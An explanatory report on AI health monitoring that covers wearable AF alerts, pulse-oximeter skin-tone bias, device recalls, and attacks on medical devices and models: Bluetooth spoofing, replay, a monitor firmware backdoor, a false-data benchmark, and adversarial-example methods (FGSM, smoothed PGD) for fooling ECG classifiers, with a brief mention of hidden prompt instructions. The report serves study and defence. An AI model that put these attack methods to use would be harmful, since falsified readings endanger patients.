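# AI health monitoring in clinical decisions: how far it can be trusted and how it can be attacked

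## How AI health monitoring turns a body signal into a clinical decision

AI health monitoring uses machine-learning software to read signals from a person's body, or entries in a medical record, and report what they may mean for the person's health. The signals come from watches, adhesive patches, bedside monitors and laboratory tests. The output may be an alert on a phone, a risk score on a ward screen or a few paragraphs of written advice. Some of it goes straight to the patient, and some goes to a clinician, who may order a test or start a drug because of it.

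The tools fall into three kinds. Wearable notifications warn the wearer of a possible problem. The Apple Watch, for example, notifies its wearer of an irregular pulse that may be atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and is the main target of smartwatch alerts. Hospital early-warning scores are numbers that software calculates from an inpatient's vital signs, laboratory results and other record entries, and they rise with the patient's risk of getting worse. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US electronic health record vendor Epic Systems, scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language-model assistants, the newest kind, take in health data and answer questions about it in prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, for instance, lets people connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health to the chatbot.

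The AF notification is the easiest of these to follow from start to finish because its stages are separate and researchers have measured several of them.

### From the wrist to the alert

A watch shines light into the skin, and a detector measures how much returns. Hughes, Taylor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wearable devices and cardiovascular health* that this amount depends on the light's wavelength and on the volume of blood under the sensor, which rises and falls with every heartbeat. This optical recording of blood volume is called a photoplethysmogram (PPG). It shows when each pulse of blood reached the wrist but does not directly measure the heart's electrical activity, so software has to infer the heart's rhythm from the time between pulses.

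Wrist movement distorts the waveform in ways that can resemble an irregular pulse. Watches therefore carry an accelerometer to measure motion, and the cleaning software uses its readings to correct the PPG or discard the worst stretches. *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Osonuga, Dave and colleagues, 2026) attributes a significant reduction in false detections to the added motion data. But if AF occurs during a run, the software may discard so much data that no usable recording of the episode remains.

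A model then scores each stretch of the cleaned signal by how closely it resembles AF. At rest, the gaps between normal heartbeats vary only a little, while in AF they vary without any regular pattern. The model may be a few statistical rules or a neural network trained on labeled recordings. The watch notifies the wearer only when the score passes a threshold set by the developer, and often only after several stretches have passed it.

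The developer's choice of threshold determines which mistakes the watch makes. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. A lower threshold catches more atrial fibrillation but sends more false alerts, so it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Someone who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive alerts that are correct. PPV depends on both the model and how common the condition is among wearers.

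Current products can have low sensitivity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, has cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns of possible high blood pressure. The trade outlet Healthcare Brew reports that the feature flagged 41% of people with undiagnosed hypertension, which is its sensitivity. The other 59% got no warning, so a wearer who took the lack of a warning to mean normal blood pressure would often be wrong. Sensitivity was higher in the LINK-HF study, which Hughes and colleagues summarize. It followed 100 adults with heart failure who wore a chest patch, and its algorithms predicted hospital readmissions 6.5 days ahead with 76% to 88% sensitivity and 85% specificity. But the study was small, and its patients had recently been in hospital, so further trouble was likely.

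### From the alert to the treatment

A PPG alert is a reason to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity with one lead on a watch or up to twelve in a clinic. On a watch, the wearer has to start the recording. One electrode sits against the wrist and the wearer touches another with the opposite hand, which gives a tracing much like lead I of the standard twelve. Software then labels the rhythm.

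Manufacturers set limits on this step that few wearers are likely to have read. Hughes and colleagues found that the ECG function is unsuitable for detecting atrial fibrillation at heart rates between 100 and 150 beats per minute, according to Apple's "indications for use", the formal statement of what a medical feature is for. Apple does not recommend the function for people with other known rhythm disorders, and it tells users not to take clinical action on the result without consulting a professional.

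Timing makes confirmation harder still, because AF often comes and goes. A clinician who sees a normal ECG a week after an alert can't tell whether the alert was false or the AF had stopped. The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 adults without known AF, and 0.52% of them, roughly 2,200 people, received an irregular pulse notification. Among those who later wore an ECG patch and returned it with usable data, about 34% had AF. When the investigators compared notifications with patch recordings from the same moment, the PPV was about 84%. Osonuga and colleagues point out that people often confuse the two figures, and attribute the lower one mainly to the delay between notification and patch and to the intermittent nature of AF. That explanation is plausible, but the 84% probably describes people whose AF recurred often, because a same-moment comparison is only possible when the watch sends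 another notification while the patch is on. The Fitbit Heart Study, with 455,699 adults, reported a PPV of 98%.

If the ECG shows AF, the clinician usually has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant, a drug that lowers the risk of stroke by preventing clots but raises the risk of bleeding. Finding more AF does not guarantee fewer strokes. The AMALFI trial compared 14-day ECG patches with usual care in 5,040 UK adults aged 65 or over at moderate to high risk of stroke. After two and a half years, the patch group had 26% more AF diagnoses, but stroke rates did not differ significantly (rate ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.53). That interval is wide enough to include either a useful benefit or a real harm. A patch records the heart's electrical activity directly and continuously, so the trial gives no reason to expect more from a watch.

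The other two kinds of tool follow the same path, with some stages changed. A sepsis score combines many measurements, and its alert goes to a nurse or doctor. No single quick test can confirm or rule out sepsis the way an ECG can for an abnormal heart rhythm. A language-model assistant may show no score or threshold. It writes its interpretation and advice together, and the reader judges how alarming they are.

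### How many people use these tools

On average, US adults who use wearables are younger and healthier than those who don't. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) reports that 37% of US adults owned a smartwatch in February 2026. Ownership was 44% among adults under 50 and 24% among those aged 65 and over, although AF becomes more common with age. In *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults*, an analysis of a 2024 national survey, 40.9% of adults used a wearable to track their health. Of these users, 12.6% described their health as fair or poor, compared with 20.4% of non-users.

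Much less of the data reaches a clinician. Pedroso and Khera, of the Yale School of Medicine, found that 14.2% shared wearable data with a healthcare provider in 2020 and 19.2% in 2024, although more than 70% were willing to. Few doctors use it routinely either. The American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 *Multi-Country Study on Consumer Wearable Data in Clinical Practice* surveyed 2,222 physicians in the United States, Canada and four European countries. Only 3% had never reviewed wearable data, but no more than 6% in any country had built it into their clinical workflow. About one in six said that a patient booked a visit because of wearable data at least once a week.

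The usual source on AI tools that count as medical devices is the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the 1,614 and cardiovascular medicine for 154, so most of the list is image-reading software, and monitoring tools are a small part. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the latest decision on the list dates from 29 June 2026, and the FDA made 335 of the decisions in 2025.

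The total is only a rough guide to how much these devices are used, because it counts products, and a product may serve millions of patients or hardly any. The FDA compiles the list by searching public authorization documents for AI-related terms and cautions that it is not comprehensive. Many consumer wearables need no clearance, so they never appear on it. Language models are also missing. Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, so assistants such as ChatGPT Health reach the public without that kind of review. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how it should assess and monitor them (FDA, 2026).

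### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is how a user feels about a tool, while trustworthiness is how much trust the evidence about its performance justifies. Users can trust a tool too much or too little. For example, a patient may believe a false alert, and a doctor may dismiss a correct one.

In the AMA study, 82% of physicians used wearables themselves, and 77% of those in the United States saw at least some clinical advantage in the data. Physicians who had built wearable data into their work were more confident in its accuracy and less worried about false positives than their colleagues were. These findings show how much physicians trust the devices. Trials are needed to show whether that trust is justified, and there are few. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that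 the FDA had authorized by early December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes that patients would notice, such as death or readmission. A device without a trial may still work well, but its benefit to patients has not been demonstrated.

Trustworthiness has several parts, and official lists divide them differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness, among others, as Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, recount. For monitoring tools, six properties cover most of the ground:

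- Accuracy is how often the output matches the truth. Sensitivity and specificity both measure it.
- Robustness is whether accuracy survives a change in conditions, such as a loose strap or a different hospital. Mamun and colleagues give the example of software that recognizes physical activity from two motion sensors and can become drastically less accurate when one of them drops out.
- Calibration is whether a score means what it appears to mean. Of all the recordings that a model scores at 80% probability of AF, about 80% should turn out to be AF.
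- Security is whether the tool keeps working when someone tries to manipulate it.
- Fairness is whether it works equally well for different groups of people. PPG is less accurate on darker skin, which Osonuga and colleagues count among the main limitations of smartwatches.
- Transparency is whether users can find out how the developer tested the tool and where it fails.

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model that is very accurate on clean recordings may still be badly calibrated, or fail as soon as someone tampers with its input.

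### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

Calling a tool secure means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. Security researchers specify this with a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

The attacker's goal might be to suppress a true alert, trigger a false one or alter written advice, for one patient or for thousands. Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where they know its design and the numerical values it learned in training, to black-box, where they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Their access is the stage in the chain from sensor to decision at which they can interfere.

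| Point of access | Stage of the chain | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Recording of the PPG or ECG | The physical signal, before any software has processed it |
| Link | Transfer from the device to a phone, server or health record | Readings on their way to the model |
| Input file | Scoring by the model | The stored recording, sometimes by amounts too small to see |
| Training data | Development of the model, before the patient's reading exists | The examples from which the model learns |
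| Prompt | Interpretation by a language model | Text that the model reads, such as an instruction hidden in an uploaded document |

A defense against one attacker may do nothing about another, because attackers differ in what they know and what they can access. For example, a man who wants a false record of AF to support an insurance claim has full control of his own watch but might know nothing about the model inside it. A dishonest employee of a software supplier might know the model thoroughly and be able to alter its training data, yet never come near a patient. For the same reason, if researchers in a published attack fooled an ECG model while holding a complete copy of it and editing its input files directly, their success is weak evidence about what a stranger could do to someone's watch.

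Accidents enter the chain at many of the same points as attacks, and researchers have studied them far more. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 studies and separated unintentional disturbances of the input, such as noise or blur, from deliberate ones. It broke the studies down into 526 combinations of medical specialty, data, model and type of robustness. Unintentional disturbances were the largest group, with 142 combinations. Only 41 of the 526 involved physiological signals such as the ECG, and about three of those (7%) dealt with deliberate attacks.

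## False readings from sensors and data links

A monitoring model scores whatever numbers reach it, so an error in the sensor or the data link becomes an error in the score. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the harm and malfunction reports that the FDA receives about devices with machine learning. In over 80% of the reported events, data was missing or wrong because of problems in capturing it. Many failures go unreported, so these reports are a poor guide to how often devices fail, but they suggest that the equipment that supplies the model's data causes many of the problems.

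### Motion, contact and skin tone

Researchers have measured sensor error most thoroughly in the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen saturation (the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen). The clip shines red and infrared light through a finger. Hemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can calculate saturation from how strongly each light signal pulses with the heartbeat.

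Anything else that changes the light can change the reading. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* lists movement and ambient light among the causes of error, and *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, adds poor circulation, skin temperature and nail polish. Electrical sensors can also give false readings. For example, a loose ECG electrode can produce a flat line, which a monitor may register as a stopped heart. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, state that up to 86% of intensive care alarms are false and attribute the false alarms to sensor drift, movement, calibration errors and differences between patients.

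Errors caused by skin pigment are harder to correct, because holding still or warming the hand does not remove them. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on live pigs in which pigment weakened the change in red-light absorption that accompanies a change in oxygen, so the oximeter's output changed less than it should have. In a patient whose oxygen is falling, the reading would therefore be too high.

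In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) studied 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to people with covid-19 for use at home, and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples taken immediately afterwards. They measured skin tone directly, using an instrument that records light reflected from the back of the hand, whereas many earlier studies had used ethnicity as a stand-in.

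At the same true oxygen level, oximeter readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the model. Even this small difference matters because the NHS told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in an estimated 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. With the worst model, most dark-skinned patients with low oxygen would have seen a reading above the threshold for seeking help. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

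The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy hides this difference because it combines steady bias and random scatter into one figure for the typical size of the error. In these devices, the scatter was so large that the figure hardly changed with skin tone. The current international standard relies on that figure, requires measurements from only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone. In January 2025, the FDA proposed testing on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. But as Martin and colleagues point out, the proposal would still accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin, about the largest they found.

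Their patients were critically ill, and poor blood flow to the fingers is known to exaggerate the skin-tone effect, so the gap may be smaller at home. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no detectable effect in 100 patients at a Brazilian hospital. But only ten of those patients had dark skin and six had light skin, so the study is too small to contradict the English one. For the two fingertip models, with skin tone measured on the back of the hand, dark skin raised the reading by an estimated two points or so. The uncertainty ranged from a fall of almost one point to a rise of nearly five, which easily includes the English result. When skin tone was measured on the fingertip, the estimates were smaller and in the opposite direction, and were also indistinguishable from zero. Random error was the bigger problem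 in Brazil. Even the best of the three oximeters could differ from the blood test by five or six points in either direction.

Neither team tested AI software, but a ward risk score that uses oxygen saturation would underestimate the risk to a patient whose reading is falsely high, however good the model is.

### Faults that harmed patients

Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 is a wearable glucose sensor that people with diabetes use in place of most fingertip blood tests. On November 24, 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of the sensors gave falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines. That line had made about 3 million of the sensors distributed in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already been used or expired.

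A person who believes a falsely low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin, and either can push blood sugar dangerously high. Abbott first reported 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all elsewhere. By January 7, 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These events may be linked to the fault, but the totals do not establish that a wrong reading caused each one. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category.

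Sometimes a machine acts on a reading before anyone has looked at it. Libre 3 sensors can send data directly to other devices, and Mitra and colleagues list an automated insulin delivery system, Twiist, that works with the Libre 3 Plus. Dosing software that receives a falsely low glucose reading could cut the insulin without the patient's confirmation.

A fault in the t:connect phone app harmed people in 2024 without producing a false reading. The app shows data from Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 insulin pump and gives the user limited control of the pump. Version 2.7 for the iPhone could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would restart it each time. This cycle created enough extra Bluetooth traffic to drain the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down early and stop delivering insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by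 too little insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 recalled devices in the United States and 224 reported injuries by April 15, 2024, with no deaths.

In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged that some customers' batteries were still running down after the first corrective update in March. The company counted 107 confirmed adverse events, fewer than the FDA did, possibly because it included only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention. It also knew of two hospitalizations. It released another corrective update on August 20.

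### Deliberate interference

Both of those failures were accidents. Someone who wanted to cause a false reading could interfere at several points, starting with the sensor.

An attacker can use electromagnetic radiation to induce a voltage in a sensor's wiring, which the electronics then record as if it came from the patient. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan et al., 2024) cites research that found glucose monitors vulnerable to this attack. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cite a 2016 paper on feeding a false signal to a sensor in an infusion pump. Both are laboratory demonstrations. The attacker would normally have to bring equipment close to the patient, which rules out most strangers. But encryption offers no protection, because the reading is already false when the device encrypts it.

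**Interception over Bluetooth.** Many wearables send their readings to a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker poses as the phone to the sensor and as the sensor to the phone, and can then read or change the data sent between them. Researchers at University College London did this to ECG monitors, oximeters and blood pressure sensors with low-cost testing tools, according to Help Net Security's *Your wearable knows your heartbeat, but who else does?*. They intercepted and altered the signals and disrupted the connection with the app. This too was a laboratory demonstration, and an attacker elsewhere would need to be within radio range. Help Net Security names no models and reports no success rates, so it is unclear how many products on sale have the same weakness.

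False-data injection means replacing or altering readings before they reach a model. Elnawawy and colleagues demonstrated it on a system that predicts a person's blood glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead to help suggest an insulin dose. The model in the commercial app they took as their example is not public, so they used a published prediction method instead. They assumed that the insulin pump and the cloud server were secure, and attacked only the Bluetooth link from the glucose meter, through a known vulnerability. They crafted the false values to mislead the model and introduced them through an accessory that the app's developer might never have tested.

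Small leaks of information can make false readings harder to detect. An attacker who can read meal times and recent insulin doses from a patient's phone can choose false glucose values that fit them, which the software is then less likely to reject as implausible. A security reviewer who examined only the phone might rate that leak as minor.

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 FDA-authorized devices that use machine learning and judged 11 of them susceptible to false-data injection. They matched each device's likely model type and connected equipment to published attacks and known vulnerabilities, though they had to guess the model for several devices. The weaknesses they list are potential ones, because they did not break into the 11 products.

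**Replay of old data.** An attacker who can't fake a convincing signal can record a real one and send it again later. The monitor might then receive a patient's normal heartbeat from an hour ago while her condition gets worse. Every recorded beat is genuine, so a check for strange-looking signals has little to detect. Encryption alone doesn't prevent replay, because the attacker can resend an encrypted message without reading it. The receiver also has to check that each message is new. The evidence on replay below comes from laboratory tests on stored recordings.

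An attacker who controls a patient monitor could falsify its display, alarms and exported data together. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor for vital signs. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* describes two hidden functions in all three versions of the firmware (built-in software) that it covers. One contacts a fixed internet address, and the other can leak patient data. The warning also covered the Epsimed MN-120, and resellers may have sold the Contec monitor under other names too.

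According to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, the hidden function starts when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. It bypasses the device's network settings and switches the network connection on if it is off. The monitor can then download and run files without verifying them. The address it connects to belongs to a university with no apparent link to the manufacturer, according to a CISA statement that SecurityWeek quotes.

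CISA calls the function a backdoor, though machine-learning researchers use that word for a behavior hidden in a trained model. The update trigger is also consistent with a carelessly designed update feature, but the danger to patients is the same either way. The Hacker News' *Critical Backdoor in Contec* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 7.7 out of 10. The flaw was not known to have been used in an attack as of March 2025, when GCVE last updated its entry and CISA's rating for exploitation was still "none".

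### Testing whether anyone would notice

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins write that real tampering with readings from connected medical devices (the Internet of Medical Things, or IoMT) is uncommon and that staging it in a hospital would be unsafe. Their benchmark, IoMT-SecAlarmBench, therefore adds simulated attacks to real recordings. The recordings come from a public set of 750 intensive-care records released for a 2015 competition on false alarms. Of these, 627 include both an ECG and a PPG. Each lasts about five minutes and contains an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 231 of the alarms true and 396 false.

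The researchers selected 1,173 clean ten-second stretches and altered each one in more than 30 ways. Because they kept the originals, they could check whether an alarm would have sounded without the attack, which nobody can do with a recording of a real attack. The alterations were of four types:

- Replay replaces part of the signal with an earlier recording from the same patient or another one.
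- In-range changes add a spike, a frozen value, a gradual drift or a constant offset, and stay within plausible limits. The benchmark reserves the term "false data injection" for these.
- Out-of-range changes push the signal beyond those limits.
- Rate warping speeds up or slows down four seconds of both signals together, by 5% to 35%, to imitate a change in heart rate.

The simulated attacker controlled only the ECG, only the PPG, both signals independently, or both in coordination. The coordinated setting includes rate warping.

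Ugwuabonyi and Perkins ran six general-purpose detectors on the altered signals: five neural networks and Isolation Forest, an older method based on decision trees. All six learned from normal recordings and flagged signals that looked different. The researchers also built a check for this task. It compares the heart rate in the ECG with the pulse rate in the PPG, and tests whether a pulse follows each heartbeat after a plausible delay.

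| Attack | Share flagged, across the six detectors | Alarms silenced when the ECG and PPG must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range changes to the PPG | 89–98% | 45% |
| In-range changes to the PPG | 38–68% | 23% |
| Replay in the PPG | 10–20% | 38% |
| Rate warping of both signals | 4–10% | 24% |
| Coordinated replay in both signals | No better than chance | 48% |

The detection figures for in-range and out-of-range changes exclude brief spikes, which were hard to detect but rarely changed an alarm. The researchers set the detectors to flag about 10% of normal stretches, or 5% for rate warping, so the detection rates for replay and warping are only slightly above what false flags alone would produce. The purpose-built check did no better and caught 7% of the PPG replays. Beat timing in intensive-care patients varies so much within ten seconds that two replayed seconds did not stand out.

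### How one signal can silence an alarm

Requiring the ECG and PPG to agree is a common way to reduce false alarms. Suppose noise makes each signal look alarming one time in ten. If the two sources of noise are unrelated, both signals will look alarming together only one time in a hundred. A loose ECG electrode, for instance, doesn't usually disturb the PPG sensor on the finger.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins compared two simple reference monitors. The one that used only the ECG sounded on 52% of the false alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating. The other, which also required the PPG to indicate asystole, sounded on 4.5%. But it detected only 65% of the true asystole alarms, compared with 88% for the ECG-only monitor.

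Under the agreement rule, the alarm sounds only when both the ECG and the PPG show an emergency. An attacker who makes the PPG look normal can therefore silence the alarm even when the ECG correctly shows an emergency. Replaying two seconds of PPG silenced 38% of the alarms that would otherwise have sounded. The same attack had no effect on the ECG-only monitor.

An attacker can trigger false alarms more easily on the ECG-only monitor. Out-of-range changes to the ECG caused a false alarm in 41% of the stretches of recording, compared with about 2% when the PPG had to agree. Requiring agreement therefore makes it harder to fake an emergency but easier to hide a real one. Sounding the alarm when either signal looks dangerous would do the reverse, but would also cause many more false alarms. The percentages for silenced alarms under the agreement rule are rough estimates because they come from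 only 47 stretches.

The researchers trained a detector on labeled attacks to sort stretches of readings into attacks, sensor faults and genuine medical events. It scored 0.97 at recognizing attacks, where 1 is perfect, but it identified only 2 of 92 genuine medical events and labeled 71 of the others as attacks. A hospital that used it to filter alarms would dismiss most real emergencies as tampering. Changing the training data helped only a little.

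The attacks in this semi-synthetic benchmark are simulated, so it can't show how often real attacks happen or how hard it would be to get between a sensor and a hospital's records. The two reference monitors cover only alarms for a stopped, very slow or very fast heart, and a commercial monitor might respond differently. The recordings leave out network traffic, which might reveal an attacker, and nurses, who might look at the patient and notice that the screen is wrong. The researchers also didn't tune the detectors' settings, so tuning might improve detection. On the other hand, the simulated attackers followed a fixed plan. They never tested their changes against a detector or calculated them from a model, and an attacker who did either might be harder to catch.

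## Adversarial examples: small signal changes that mislead a classifier

An attacker who has a copy of a monitoring model can calculate which changes to a recording will mislead it. The altered recording is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers call the change a perturbation. If the perturbation is small enough, the altered recording looks the same as the original to a cardiologist.

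Researchers studied adversarial examples in other fields before they studied them in medicine. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) dates the first formal description of adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers reworded messages to get past filters. Ten years later, computer-vision researchers found that they could fool image classifiers with changes too small to see. By 2019, researchers had made adversarial examples for essentially every kind of machine-learning model they had studied.

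### How an attacker calculates a perturbation

During training, software adjusts a model's internal values, its weights, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the recording instead, to make the loss as large as possible within a limit on the size of the change:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

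- x is the original recording, a list of voltage samples, and y is its correct label, such as "AF".
- f is the model, so f(x + δ) is its output for the altered recording.
- L is the loss.
- δ (delta) is the perturbation, with one value, δᵢ, for each sample.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest change that the attacker allows to any sample.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds an approximate answer in one step:

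x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x′ is the adversarial example, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises or falls as each sample increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. FGSM therefore raises a sample by ε if that increases the loss, and otherwise lowers it by ε.

The gradient is only accurate close to the original recording. In a neural network the slopes change as the recording changes, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

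xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Here, t counts the steps, the starting point x₀ is the original recording, and α (alpha) is the step size. After each step, Clip pulls any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Despite the name "projected gradient descent" (PGD), the attack takes steps to increase the loss. The 2024 paper *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes PGD as the most common algorithm for attacks with this kind of limit.

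Both methods are white-box attacks because the attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can use the same formulas to reduce the loss for that answer.

### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each sample by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model takes 3,000 ECG samples as input, or ten seconds at 300 samples per second. A score above zero means AF, and a score below zero means a normal rhythm. The average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, is 0.01. The model correctly gives a patient with AF a score of +0.5.

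The attacker now changes every sample by 0.02, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002 on average. But all 3,000 push in the same direction:

3,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.6

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.1, and the model classifies the rhythm as normal. An attacker who altered only one average sample would have to change it by 60 to get the same shift, which would produce an enormous spike in the tracing.

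Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, random changes of 0.02 would typically shift the score by about 0.01, some 55 times less than the attack. A model can therefore be accurate on noisy recordings and still be easy to fool, so a developer who tests it on noisy signals learns very little about its security. Finlayson and colleagues write in *Science* that adversarial noise has a near-zero probability of occurring by chance, so its existence does not make a model inaccurate in ordinary use.

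Neural networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over small distances. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the usual explanation for adversarial examples. Early researchers also blamed a shortage of training data, which leaves a model with little guidance about most possible inputs.

Cardiologists are harder to fool in this way because they rely on coarser features. They look at the time between heartbeats and at the P wave, a small bump before each main spike. A change of a few microvolts per sample barely affects either.

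### Fooling a rhythm classifier

Han, Hu and colleagues brought the problem to doctors' attention in *Nature Medicine* with *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). They had already described the method in a 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*.

They used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. Of these, 5,076 were labeled normal, 758 AF, 2,415 another rhythm and 279 too noisy to read. The researchers trained a 13-layer neural network, a winning design from the competition, on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the other 10%. It labeled 88% of the test recordings correctly, close to the best performance at the time.

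Ordinary PGD fooled the network but left visible traces. Each step moves every sample up or down by the same fixed amount, so the finished perturbation tends to jump between flat levels. On an ECG, these jumps look like small square waves, which a heart doesn't produce.

Han and colleagues removed the square waves by smoothing the perturbation. They replaced each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, giving closer neighbors more weight. They did this with five averaging windows, from 5 to 19 samples wide, and averaged the five results.

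An attacker who smoothed a finished perturbation would weaken it. In the linear example, two neighboring samples may need changes in opposite directions, and averaging would cancel them. The researchers therefore built the smoothing into the calculation:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

Here θ (theta) is a raw perturbation, Kᵢ is one of the m = 5 sets of averaging weights, and ⊛ means "smooth with". PGD adjusts θ, but the network receives only the smoothed result, so the search selects for changes that still work after smoothing. The researchers ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting point and then 40 steps on θ. Averaging can't produce a value larger than its largest input, so the smoothed perturbation stayed within the original size limit.

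The attack changed the network's label on 74% of the test recordings that it had originally classified correctly. For AF recordings, the researchers aimed for the label "normal", an error that could leave a patient without treatment to prevent a stroke. For the other recordings, any wrong label counted as a success. In the two illustrated examples, the network assigned 100% confidence to the wrong label.

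Two clinicians, a board-certified medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then examined the recordings. In the first test, they judged whether each original recording and its altered version showed the same class of rhythm. On average they said yes for 246.5 of the 250 pairs, so they thought the diagnosis had changed in only 1.4%.

In the second test, the clinicians tried to pick out the altered recording from each of 100 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack (65% for the electrophysiologist and 59% for the other clinician). The smoothed recordings were very hard to recognize, though perhaps not impossible, and two readers are too few to settle it. Clinicians in practice would have a harder task, because they would have no original to compare and no reason to suspect tampering.

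Adversarial examples could usually be altered slightly and still fool the network. The researchers made 1,000 versions of one example, each time adding fresh random noise and smoothing the signal again, and all 1,000 fooled the network. They could make new examples this way from 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. Joining the first half of one version to the second half of another also produced a working example. An attacker's calculation can therefore contain small errors and still succeed, although random noise alone would almost never produce a working perturbation.

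But the researchers had a complete copy of the network and edited stored files. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), they acknowledged that a hacker would struggle to do the same with data from a real device. They still wanted developers to test for the weakness before such products were approved for public use.

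### Attacking a live ECG

The attack on stored recordings is difficult to use outside the laboratory because the attacker calculates the perturbation for a complete recording. A live monitor receives the signal as the heart produces it, so the attacker can't calculate a change for a heartbeat that hasn't happened yet.

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tried to mislead an ECG classifier with "adversarial beats", short waveforms calculated in advance and added to the signal as it arrives. The attacker can't time the injection exactly, so the waveform has to work on any heartbeat and at any position within it. It also has to survive the filters that remove noise from an ECG and be low enough in amplitude that the software doesn't count it as an extra heartbeat.

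To meet these conditions, the researchers maximized the waveform's average effect over many heartbeats and random shifts in time. They penalized frequencies that the filters would remove and lowered the waveform's height as far as they could without losing too much of the effect. *ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) had already used random shifts and a frequency limit, but only in simulation. Its perturbations lasted about 5 to 30 seconds, and the shorter ones worked less well for some rhythms, as the linear example would suggest.

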